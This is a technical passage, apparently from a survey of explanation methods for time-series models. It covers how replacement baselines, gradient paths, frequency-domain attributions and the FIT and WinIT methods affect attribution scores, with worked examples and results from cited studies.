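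How a pipeline fills gaps in its data also affects this rule. In *CGS-Mask*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain a model that predicts death in intensive care. They filled missing vital signs with the mean and missing laboratory values with the last recorded one. The model therefore trained on many flat stretches of laboratory values, so a carried-forward value is ordinary input for it. But the rule also leaves unchanged every cell that the pipeline had already filled this way. Those cells score zero, so only fresh measurements can receive credit, which is arguably what a doctor would want.

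Drawing the substitute at random from the variable's earlier readings keeps it within the range of that patient or machine. This assumes those readings were normal. If a pump has vibrated abnormally for the whole window, the substitutes will be abnormal too, and the vibration will seem not to matter.

A moving average replaces a reading with the mean of its neighbours. Lu and colleagues give the centred version, which uses $K$ readings on each side:

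$$p_{t,d} = \frac{1}{2K}\left(\sum_{s=t-K}^{t-1} x_{s,d} + \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+K} x_{s,d}\right)$$

Replacing a reading with the average of its neighbours blurs the series, removing spikes but leaving slow movements in place. On a steady rise, every reading equals the average of its neighbours, so each one scores zero even if the model responds to the rise. An average centred on time $t$ also uses later readings, which a model that updates at every step would not yet have received.

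### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is an altered series unlike anything the model saw in training. Training does not determine the model's output on such inputs, as the rewritten forecaster in the previous section showed. For example, writing a zero into a temperature trace that stays near 37 creates a spike. If the classifier detects sensor faults, it may react to that spike, and the attribution then measures the effect of the substitute. The problem grows when a method replaces many cells at once, as Shapley calculations do. Integrated Gradients can have the same problem. Higgs and colleagues point out that its straight path can pass through states with no physical meaning even when both ends are realistic.

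The distance between the data and a series filled by each replacement rule can be measured, but the result depends on the measure. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, kept the important cells of artificial series, filled the rest in four ways and compared the results with the original data. Their generator is a network that turns a masked series into a complete one. The table gives two measures of distance, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), for a dataset with one variable and one with four. Lower values mean the filled series are closer to the original data.

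| Filling | KL, one variable | MMD, one variable | KL, four variables | MMD, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.399 | 0.167 | 0.739 | 0.248 |
| Mean | 0.325 | 0.111 | 0.455 | 0.074 |
| Random draw | 0.498 | 0.009 | 0.721 | 0.026 |
| Generator | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.014 |

Filling with the mean beats filling with zero in every comparison. Random draws are the furthest from the one-variable data by KL divergence but the closest by MMD, closer than the generator's output. Random draws also come last on both datasets by a third measure, the likelihood of each filled series under a density estimated from the data. The generator's good results are partly due to its training, which penalised distance from a reference distribution.

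Staying close to the data helped the explanations only modestly. When Zheng and colleagues removed the distribution penalty from their method, TimeX++, its AUPRC for finding the informative cells fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on one artificial dataset, from 0.759 to 0.748 on the four-variable artificial dataset, and from 0.660 to 0.642 on heart recordings. Removing the term that keeps the model's prediction the same lowered the two artificial-data scores much more, to 0.225 and 0.095.

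### What a conditional generator cures and what it adds

A conditional generator is a model trained on the same kind of data to sample a missing reading given the remaining ones. If it is accurate, the altered series stays plausible, and the original and rewritten forecasters from the previous section get the same scores.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tested this with FIT and WinIT, two methods with conditional generators that a later section describes. Both gave the earlier reading a score of zero for the original forecaster, the rewritten one, and a third that really does use it. Conditional replacement need not miss this dependence. The series in that test is noisy, so the latest reading does not determine the earlier one, and an accurate draw would still change the output. The zeros must come from how the methods use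 their generators or from errors in the generators.

Generator errors are easy to overlook because the filled series looks realistic. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) filled removed cells with the conditional mean of a normal distribution fitted to the training windows. On electricity transformer readings, this reconstructed the missing values worse than the training mean did in 22 of 72 tested cases, though it never did worse on weather data or exchange rates. A generator can also remove the event under study, because a model trained mostly on uneventful nights will tend to fill a gap with an uneventful night.

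A generator also needs training. Zheng and colleagues report that this takes 3 to 15 minutes for each split of the data, after which an explanation takes a single forward pass. Sampling adds random variation to the scores. In the two-reading example, the draws scatter around 1, so the signed scores average 0, but a method that averages the absolute change would give about 0.8 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Using a generator also makes correlated readings share credit, as the previous section described.

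### Experiments that change only the replacement value

The clearest demonstration comes from climate science, where Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network on simulated climates. The network estimates the global mean temperature due to external causes, such as greenhouse gases, from a map of one year's temperatures with 10,512 grid cells. The researchers explained one of its predictions, 15.4 °C for a simulated 2022, using four different replacement maps. Although the input is a map rather than a time series, three of the replacements come from other years of the same simulation, much as an analyst of sensor data might use last week's readings.

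| Replacement map | Network's output for it | Attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C |

The maps differed in pattern as well as in size. With zero as the reference, the credit went mainly to a broad band between 55° south and 55° north, which explains why the Earth is warmer than freezing. With 1850–1880, the credit moved to land and mid-latitude oceans, and the Himalayas, which had hardly stood out with zero, became one of the strongest regions. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when they used the same reference. An analyst who ran one method with zero and the other with 1850–1880 would have wrongly concluded that the methods, rather than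 the references, caused the difference.

The agreement between the methods may not extend to other models and tasks. The network has only two hidden layers, of eight and five units, and Mamalakis and colleagues explain the agreement by the simple network and a nearly linear task. In a linear model, the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of cell $i$. Changing the replacement from $a$ to $b$ shifts it by $w_i(a_i - b_i)$, which is the same for every input. The choice of replacement can therefore change which cells rank highest within one explanation, but not which inputs score highest for a given cell. In a nonlinear model, it can change both.

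*TempShap* provides the closest equivalent for forecasting. Zhao and colleagues computed Shapley values for every cell, scoring each by how much it reduced the forecast's squared error. They trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets, with 24 time steps of input and 24 of output. In all nine cases they replaced removed readings with the training mean, then repeated the analysis with random draws and with a conditional fill. They summarized each set of scores by its centroid, the average position in the window weighted by the size of the scores. Compared with the training mean, random draws moved the centroid by at most 1.4 time steps, with a median of 0.3. The conditional fill moved it by about one step or less in eight cases and by three in the ninth, a recurrent network forecasting exchange rates.

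The centroid is only a coarse check on agreement, because two sets of scores could disagree about most individual cells and still have almost the same centroid. Zhao and colleagues report that most of their profiles over time are nearly uniform. A perfectly flat profile over 24 steps numbered from 0 has its centroid at 11.5, and the nine reported centroids lie between 11.4 and 14.3. The experiment shows that the replacement value rarely changed roughly how far back in time the scores were centred, but it provides little evidence about the ranking of cells.

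Evidence from other fields suggests replacing removed readings with the mean rather than zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which zero was unreliable and a mean image or channel means gave better results. But which replacement works better depends on the test, and tests that delete readings also need a rule for replacing them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for linear models this rule determines which attribution method scores best. A later section covers this problem.

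### Choosing a value and reporting the choice

The analyst should first decide what to compare the model's output with. For an intensive-care alarm, the comparison could be with the output for a typical patient, which calls for the training mean or random draws from the training data. It could also be with the output an hour ago, which calls for the readings from that time, or with the output expected from the other readings, which calls for a conditional generator. If the analyst has no comparison in mind, the gradient is an option because it needs no replacement value.

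Mamalakis and colleagues think that a classifier needs only one reference, since the classes already provide a contrast. They recommend an input that carries no information, to which the model gives every class the same probability. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* similarly looks for a neutral input on the boundary between classes. But the damage classifier of Franz and colleagues shows why one reference may be too few. Besides the zero series, they use one reference that removes each channel's average level but keeps its fluctuations, and another that removes the fluctuations but keeps the level. Integrated Gradients scores the differences between the sample and the reference, so the reference without the average levels gives scores for the levels, and the one without the fluctuations gives scores for the fluctuations. For a linear model, the two sets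 of scores would add up to the scores from the zero series.

When the zero series was used as the replacement, the attribution for one sample from an undamaged beam was concentrated in bursts at three neighbouring sensors on the leading edge. Franz and colleagues take this as a sign that the network responds to the local shape of the signal. Using the series that keeps only the levels would test that interpretation more directly.

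One quick check is to run the model on the replacement series itself. If the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 on that series and 0.95 on the real input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores will add up to only 0.05, even if the heat map shows strong contrasts. Another quick check is to plot a few altered series and look for spikes or flat stretches that never occur in the data. An analyst using a generator should also hide some known readings and compare the generator's error on them with the error from filling in the training mean.

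A report should state the replacement value, whether it is applied before or after scaling, the model's output for the replacement series and, if values are drawn at random, the number of draws. Comparisons of attribution methods should use the same replacement value for every method. On standardised series, trying a range of constants is a simple way to test how sensitive the results are to this value. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) uses constants from −2 to 2 in its deletion tests, which covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

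How to interpret a disagreement between replacement rules depends on which rules disagree. Using the training mean and carrying the last value forward measure different things, so a gap between their scores is a finding about the series, and the report should include both. Random draws measure nearly the same thing as the training mean, so a large gap between those two suggests a strongly nonlinear model or out-of-distribution inputs, and the scores then need more caution. Researchers should also test the specific claim they are making. If the claim is that blood pressure in the last hour drove the alarm, they should report the rank of those cells under each rule, because the overall correlation between heat maps can stay high even when those cells drop out of the top ten.

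## Gradient methods for sequences

Gradients and Integrated Gradients need little computation, so analysts often try them first. Both have trouble with sequences. In recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, the gradient with respect to early readings can shrink to almost nothing. Integrated Gradients usually scales the whole window towards zero at once, which keeps the shape of the series and can create inputs unlike any in the training data.

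### Early readings in recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a summary of the past, its hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next. The gradient of the output $S$ with respect to an early reading has to pass back through every later state:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $J_i$ is the derivative of the state at step $i$ with respect to the state one step earlier.

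*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) analyses this product for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps. Once the terms multiplied by weight matrices are negligible, each factor is roughly the forget gate times two other numbers between 0 and 1. If each factor is 0.9, about 4% of the gradient survives 30 steps and less than 0.1% survives 70. The loss can be milder than this formula suggests, because the derivation follows only the hidden state. An LSTM also passes its memory cell along directly, and on that path only the forget gate shrinks the gradient.

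To test the effect, the researchers generated noise with 100 variables and 100 time steps. They raised a block of cells by 1 in one class and lowered it by 1 in the other. The table shows each network's accuracy and the overlap between its gradient map and the data, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
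|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence about gradients, because the LSTM barely beat guessing and a blank map could be an accurate explanation of it. The middle row is stronger evidence, because the network could only have reached 98.6% by using steps 30 to 70, yet its gradient map had no measurable overlap with them. However, the overlap measure compares sizes as well as positions, so a map whose gradients were all tiny would score near zero even if it ranked the cells correctly.

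Input-cell attention modifies the network so that each step receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. This gives the gradient a short route from the last step to every input. Someone explaining an LSTM already in use would have to replace it to benefit.

Saliency guided training also changes the network. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, set the cells with the smallest gradients to random values during training and penalised the network if its output changed. An LSTM trained this way found the informative cells wherever they lay in the window, while an ordinarily trained LSTM favoured late ones. The gains depended on the architecture. Across ten artificial datasets, the precision of Integrated Gradients, measured relative to random scores, rose from 0.233 to 0.291 for temporal convolutional networks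 (TCNs), which slide filters along the time axis, but fell from 0.061 to 0.044 for transformers. For ordinary LSTMs it improved but stayed below that of random scores. In an image experiment, each pass through the training data took about three times as long as in ordinary training.

### Scoring time steps and variables separately

Gradient maps can also find the right moment but highlight nearly every variable there, as the first section described. In their 2020 benchmark paper, Ismail and colleagues proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) to separate the two questions. TSR wraps around any attribution method $R$, such as the plain gradient, and works as follows:

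1. Compute the attribution map $R(X)$ for the original window.
2. For each time step $t$, set all variables at that step to zero and compute the map again. The time score $\Delta_t$ is the sum of the absolute changes over the whole map.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one variable $d$ to zero and sum the changes in the same way. This gives a variable score $\Delta_{t,d}$.
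4. Multiply the two, so that cell $(t, d)$ scores $\Delta_t \times \Delta_{t,d}$.

(In the third step, the printed formula zeroes the variable at every time step, while its comment and the paper's cost estimate refer to one step.)

The table gives the AUPRC for a TCN on two artificial datasets, one with the informative block in a fixed place and one where it moves between samples. Ismail and colleagues weight each cell by the size of its score when computing precision and recall.

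| Method | Fixed block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.335 |

TSR beat the other methods on both datasets, and its lead over the plain gradient was larger for the moving block. The scores are still far from 1. In the standard fixed-block data, more than 35% of the cells carry signal, so a random choice would be right about a third of the time.

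TSR did not improve SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. Ismail and colleagues suspect the noise is the cause, which is plausible because two SmoothGrad maps of the same window can differ even when nothing is masked. TSR with the plain gradient also fails on linear models. The gradient of the forecaster $f = x_2$ is $(0, 1)$ for every input, so masking never changes the map and every cell scores zero. Applying TSR to Integrated Gradients avoids this, because the Integrated Gradients map depends on the input values as well as the gradients.

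TSR's other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 50 time steps and 50 variables, it needs up to 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 maps, or 300 if the threshold skips 90% of the steps. If each map is an Integrated Gradients map with 50 gradient evaluations, the full calculation takes 127,500 evaluations. A faster variant masks each time step once and each variable once over the whole window, for a total of 100 maps. It can't represent a pattern in which sensor A matters at minute 10 and sensor B at minute 40, because multiplying the scores also highlights A at minute 40 and B at minute 10.

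*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) kept the multiplication but measured the change in the model's output instead of the change in a map. It replaces each time step, and then each single cell, with random values and records how much the output changes. It then multiplies each cell's effect by the normalised effect of its time step. WinTSR needs no second attribution method, and for forecasting models it gives separate scores for each horizon. A window of 96 hours and 5 variables takes 96 + 480 = 576 runs of the model. On the most accurate forecasting model in the study, a transformer, WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and TSR took 1,002. Across all the experiments, WinTSR was 32 to 367 times faster.

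Islam and Fox compared eleven methods on electricity use, road traffic and hospital mortality, with five models for each. They deleted the highest-scored cells and measured the change in output, then repeated the test keeping only those cells. WinTSR had the best average rank on all three datasets. Plain occlusion came second each time, so WinTSR may owe much of its success to its occlusion step. The deletion test also resembles how occlusion computes its scores, which may favour both methods. Integrated Gradients sometimes did best on the deletion test. For the transformer's electricity forecasts, deleting Integrated Gradients' top-scored cells changed the output by 16.1, against 12.7 for WinTSR and 10.7 for occlusion, but the method came last when the model saw only the top cells.

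Despite its name, WinTSR masks one time step at a time, not a window of steps. It therefore has the problem Leung and colleagues raised, that neighbouring readings can stand in for the masked one. Duplicate sensors cause a similar failure. For the alarm that takes the higher of two identical temperatures, masking the whole step turns the alarm off, so the time score is high. Masking either sensor alone changes nothing, so the product of the time and cell scores is zero for both. With only one variable, the two scores measure the same thing, and WinTSR ranks steps essentially as occlusion does. Its scores are also unsigned.

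### A path that keeps the shape of the series

When the replacement value is zero, each point on the path of Integrated Gradients is $\alpha x$, the original window multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so every peak and dip shrinks in proportion. Jang and colleagues object that the method therefore never tests the model on windows where the relation between readings breaks down. They also argue that the shrunken windows may be unlike the training data. The shrunken windows certainly are if the pipeline scales every training window to the same standard deviation, because theirs is smaller. For other data this is less clear, since a window from a quiet night may resemble a scaled-down window from a busy one.

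One example is an alarm whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the fall between two readings grows from 0 to 0.1, and then stays at 1. For the window $(2, 1)$, the fall at point $\alpha$ on the path is $\alpha$. The output therefore changes only in the first tenth of the path, where both readings are close to zero, and an approximation with 20 evenly spaced points has only about two there. The exact scores are $(2, -1)$. The latest reading gets −1 even though setting it to zero would leave the alarm on.

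TIMING, the method of Jang and colleagues, holds some readings at their real values while it scales the rest. A mask $M$ marks the scaled cells with 1 and the held cells with 0. The score of a cell is an average over random masks in which that cell is one of those being scaled:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\alpha M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

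Here $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. If every cell is scaled, the formula gives Integrated Gradients. If only one cell is scaled, the integral equals the change in output when that cell is set to zero, which is occlusion. TIMING averages over cases between these two. In the alarm example, holding each reading fixed with probability one half gives $(1.5, -0.5)$. The latest reading's score is the average of −1, its score when both readings shrink together, and 0, its score when the earlier reading stays at 2.

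The held cells form segments, each a run of consecutive time steps in one variable. For hospital records with 48 hours and 32 variables, Jang and colleagues used 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, so the longest segments cover a variable's entire record. Holding segments did slightly better than holding scattered cells on a deletion metric explained in a later section. The partly held windows are closer to the original than uniformly scaled ones, but they can still be implausible because values can jump where a held segment meets scaled readings.

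Computing the formula directly would take a full path for each mask, or 2,500 gradients for 50 masks and 50 path points. TIMING instead draws a new mask at each path point and needs only 50 gradients. This works because the formula averages over masks and then over the path, and when the slopes are bounded, the order of averaging doesn't matter, so one random mask at each point gives an unbiased estimate of the double average. For each cell, the algorithm counts only the points at which that cell was scaled. Segments cover the middle of the window more often than its ends, so scores for the middle use fewer points and are likely to be noisier.

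TIMING keeps two properties of Integrated Gradients. If the input differs from the replacement in only one cell and the outputs differ, that cell gets a nonzero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. The second property does not apply to the original and rewritten forecasters from the section on dependence, because they agree only on inputs that can occur. Their slopes are constant, so no mask can change the scores, and the rewritten forecaster still gets $(-0.5, 1.5)$.

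TIMING loses completeness. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two readings, and the readings are $(1, 3)$. Holding each reading fixed with probability one half gives the scores $(1, ½)$, which add up to 1.5, although the output is 1. An analyst can therefore use these scores to rank cells but can't present them as shares of the alarm.

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), a paper on locating actions in time, lists several other ways researchers have changed the path. Guided IG uses the gradients to choose a path, SPI averages over random paths on which readings move only towards their real values, and Spectral IG restores a signal's frequency components in order.

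On standardised data with a zero baseline, a reading below the mean is negative, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives it an attribution with the opposite sign to its average slope. For the forecaster that repeats the latest reading, this is right, because a reading of −1 lowers the forecast by 1 and gets a score of −1. *Right on Time* (2024), which trains forecasting and classification models by constraining their explanations, treats the sign change as a defect and multiplies by the absolute value of the reading instead. In this example, that gives +1 and breaks completeness.

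The other problem arises when the reference is a real signal. In a heart recording, the peaks of the reference beat have to line up with those of the patient's beat, which *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) identifies as a particular difficulty. If one peak comes slightly later than the other, the difference between the beats contains two spikes, and Integrated Gradients may attribute both to the patient's heart when they come from the timing of the recording.

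### When the signal is a rhythm

Some models respond to a rhythm, and no single reading carries it. Take a window of four readings and a model that measures the strength of a wave completing one cycle in that window:

$$f(x) = \tfrac14\left[(x_0 - x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_3)^2\right]$$

A wave of height 1 gives an output of 1 wherever its peak falls. A constant level or a wave that completes two cycles gives 0. The table compares Integrated Gradients attributions from a zero baseline for the four readings and for the frequency components of the same window.

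| Window | Scores of the four readings | Score of the level | Score of the one-cycle wave | Score of the two-cycle wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (½, 0, ½, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, ½, 0, ½) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 5, 4, 5) | (3, 0, −2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two windows contain the same wave with its peaks at different times, and the time scores shift to different readings. In the third window, a constant 5 is added to the wave. The model ignores this constant, but the time scores grow to 3 and −2. The frequency scores are the same in all three windows and correctly describe the model.

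Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, give a general way to compute such scores for a model that takes readings as input. The Fourier transform $T$ rewrites a window $x$ as a set of waves $z$, and the inverse transform $T^{-1}$ turns the waves back into readings. Putting the inverse transform in front of the model gives $f(T^{-1}(z))$, which has the same output as $f(x)$ but takes waves as input. The calculation then has four steps:

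1. Transform the window and the replacement series into waves, $z$ and $z'$.
2. Move in a straight line from $z'$ to $z$, converting each point back into readings and running the model on them.
3. Pass the gradient back through the model and then through the inverse transform, to get the slope for each wave.
4. Average the slopes along the path and multiply by the distance that each wave has travelled.

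Each $z_k$ is a complex number that records both the height of a wave and the position of its peak, so the formula includes a real part:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - z'_k)\right]d\alpha$$

Kechris and colleagues prove that these scores still add up to the difference in output. The transform of a real signal stores most waves twice, at a positive and a negative frequency, so a plot should add the two scores for each of these waves, as the table above does.

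If the time scores already exist, the conversion takes almost no extra work. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) divides each reading's score among the waves in proportion to their contributions to that reading. In the window $(6, 5, 4, 5)$, the scores divided by the readings are $(½, 0, -½, 0)$. The level contributes 5 to every reading and gets 5 × ½ − 5 × ½ = 0. The one-cycle wave contributes $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and gets ½ + ½ = 1, as in the table. With Integrated Gradients from zero, this method gives the same result as the four steps above.

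The shortcut fails when a reading is exactly zero, because the method replaces the resulting 0/0 with 0. For the window $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, the shortcut gives ½ to the level and ½ to the wave, although the correct scores are still 0 and 1. Saving the average slopes before multiplying them by the readings avoids the division.

Vielhaben and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies a speaker's sex from the raw sound wave. In the time domain, the scores were spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording and did not reveal the network's strategy. In the frequency domain, they concentrated on a fundamental tone between 180 and 200 Hz, which is typical of female voices, and on its multiples.

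Kechris and colleagues tested their scores on a network they had built by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network had to separate waves near 1 Hz from waves near 4 Hz, using one filter that passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passed those above. For a wave of amplitude $a$ and a filter that multiplies that amplitude by $b$, the corresponding output is $ab/\pi$. The frequency method assigns all of this output to the wave, so scores computed over a range of frequencies trace the filter's response. The time map of the same network only marked readings at regular intervals.

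They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one example with an error of 0.93 beats per minute, the scores peaked at the heart's frequency and at twice that frequency. In another with an error of 26.78, the scores highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, which suggests that the network had followed interference such as arm movement. A user could use this difference to recognize estimates that shouldn't be trusted.

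Deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimated heart rate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10.13. This comparison favors the frequency scores, because a steady rhythm occupies a few frequencies but every time point. Randomly chosen frequencies are a fairer baseline, and deleting them changed the estimate by only 8.53.

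A Fourier transform of the whole window does not show when a rhythm occurred. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the window into slices and gives a score for each slice and frequency. Shorter slices locate a rhythm better in time but separate frequencies less well. A one-second slice cannot reliably separate heart rates of 60 and 90 beats per minute, which are 0.5 Hz apart. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the scores in a slice add up to the total score of its readings only if the slices have sharp edges and don't overlap.

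When a model's gradients are unavailable, an analyst can mask frequencies instead. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) masks either frequencies alone or combinations of time and frequency. On recordings of spoken digits, it performed about as well as the gradient method of Kechris and colleagues in a test that deletes the highest-scored components. The gradient method was slightly worse with frequencies alone (0.19 against 0.160, where lower is better) and slightly better with time and frequency combined (0.099 against 0.104).

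The same construction works for any differentiable, invertible transform. Kechris and colleagues split a brain recording into statistically independent sources and found that a seizure detector's attribution scores fell mainly on the source containing most of the epileptic activity. They also split the input of a forecasting model into trend and seasonal parts. The model's long-range forecasts were too low, and the scores attributed most of the error to the trend, which the model underestimated by 21%, compared with 5.1% for the seasonal part. Scores for individual time steps, computed for the same forecasts, mostly highlighted the last few readings.

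An analyst has to choose the transform before seeing any scores, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean but misleading map. For example, a brief spike contains nearly all frequencies, so a frequency map would spread it across the whole spectrum. The analyst can guard against this by also computing the time scores, which would concentrate on the spike.

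## Scoring readings by how they change a running prediction

Intensive-care risk scores and server alarms are running predictions, which a model recomputes whenever new readings arrive. Integrated Gradients and the other methods in the previous section mostly explain one value of such a prediction, but users often care more about its latest change. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50% sepsis risk, which is an improvement for a patient who was at 90% but a deterioration for one who was at 10%.

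### How FIT scores a new reading

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for models that output a probability for each outcome at every time step. FIT measures how far those probabilities move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as they separate. The score of the new reading of variable $S$ at time $t$ is

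$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

The first term is the whole shift since the previous step. The second is the shift that remains unexplained when the model learns only the new reading of $S$. The model still needs values for the other variables, so FIT samples them:

1. Train a generator to predict the next readings from the past. This needs no labels.
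2. At time $t$, take the model's current output and its output at the previous step.
3. Keep the real new reading of $S$ and draw the other new readings from the generator, given the past and the kept reading.
4. Run the model on each draw, average the outputs and compute the score.

Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and observing the new heart rate alone gives 0.6. The total shift is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} = 1.03$ nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The remaining shift, from 0.6 to 0.7, is 0.02 nats, so heart rate scores about 1.03 − 0.02 = 1.01. A variable whose new reading alone leaves the risk at 0.1 scores 1.03 − 1.03 = 0.

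A negative score means that the reading alone moves the prediction further from its updated value. If a normal blood pressure alone would have lowered the risk to 0.05, the unexplained shift is 1.50 and the score is −0.47. The sign does not depend on whether a reading raises or lowers the risk. When the risk falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and heart rate alone lowers it to 0.2, heart rate scores +0.76. If two new readings push the risk in opposite directions and cancel, the first term is zero and both readings get negative scores.

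FIT keeps one new reading and samples the rest from its generator, while occlusion removes one reading and keeps the rest, so they fail in opposite cases. If two sensors always agree and the generator has learned this, FIT credits each with the whole shift in the prediction, while occlusion gives both zero. If an alarm needs two high readings together, FIT gives each almost no credit. FIT can avoid this by scoring a set of variables together, such as heart rate and blood pressure, but the user has to know which set to try.

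### An effect that arrives after its cause

Suppose a model takes three variables as input and raises its predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.9 two steps after the first one spikes. If the spike comes at step 5, the predicted risk jumps at step 7. The prediction does not change at step 5, so FIT gives the spike no credit.

At step 7 the whole shift is 1.76 nats. FIT keeps the entire history, including the spike, when it computes the unexplained part, so the model outputs 0.9 whatever values the generator supplies for step 7. The unexplained shift is therefore zero, and all three variables score 1.76, including the two that the model ignores. This happens because the first term uses the previous output as the prediction without new readings, which is wrong whenever the prediction would have changed anyway. Leung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in heat maps of a hospital mortality model, where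 FIT tended to mark many variables at the same time step.

Tonekaboni and colleagues placed delayed effects outside the scope of their paper. They suggested that handling these effects would need a generator covering several time steps, which WinIT uses.

### How WinIT handles the delay

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), the method of Leung and colleagues, replaces a variable's readings over a run of steps. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the absolute change in the prediction at step $b$ when a generator replaces the readings of $S$ from step $a$ to step $b$. The importance of the reading at step $a$ for the prediction at step $b$ is

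$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

and the second term drops out when $a = b$. Leung and colleagues sum the change over all classes, which doubles it for a two-class model. The numbers below use the change in risk itself.

The subtraction accounts for neighbouring readings that repeat each other. Suppose a patient's temperature jumps from 37 to 39 °C and stays there. If we remove every reading from the jump onwards, the generator continues at 37 and the fever disappears. If we remove only the readings after the first high one, it continues at 39 and the fever remains. The difference is large only for the first high reading, so WinIT scores the onset highest.

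For the delayed spike, assume that the generator always fills in ordinary readings. The table shows the effect on the prediction at step 7.

| Reading at step | Effect of removing it and all later readings | Effect of removing only the later readings | Importance for step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 (spike) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | – | 0 |

WinIT scores each reading by averaging its importance over a window of $N$ predictions, starting at the reading's own step. With $N = 3$, the spike's importance for the predictions at steps 5, 6 and 7 is 0, 0 and 0.8, so its score is 0.27. With $N = 2$, the window ends at step 6, so the spike's score is 0.

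When an alarm has just sounded, the last column of the table is more useful than the average, because the later predictions do not exist yet. The entries in that column add up to 0.8, the effect of removing the variable over the whole run.

### Window length, generators and cost

The window has to be longer than the delay. On artificial data with a delay of two steps, Leung and colleagues found that WinIT improved as the window length grew to $N = 3$ and then levelled off. On the hospital mortality model, it also improved with longer windows before levelling off. They leave choosing the window automatically to future work.

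A longer window also raises the scores of lasting effects relative to brief ones. If the risk in the example stays at 0.9, going from 3 to 10 steps raises the spike's score from 0.27 to 0.64. If the risk returns to 0.1 after a single step, the score falls to 0.08, and a weaker but lasting effect could outrank the spike. Taking the maximum over the window would keep brief effects from being averaged down, but it did slightly worse on the hospital data. Deleting the top 5% of readings lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by 0.066 with the maximum and 0.078 with the mean.

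FIT's generator models the new readings as a multivariate normal distribution with correlations between variables, so a kept heart rate informs the drawn blood pressure. WinIT's generator forecasts the removed variable from past readings alone, without using the other variables' current values. It therefore cannot reconstruct the removed reading from correlated variables, but the filled-in table can be implausible. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, removing the systolic reading puts a normal systolic value next to a collapsed mean pressure. The forecasts also become less reliable as the window grows, because the generator must predict further ahead.

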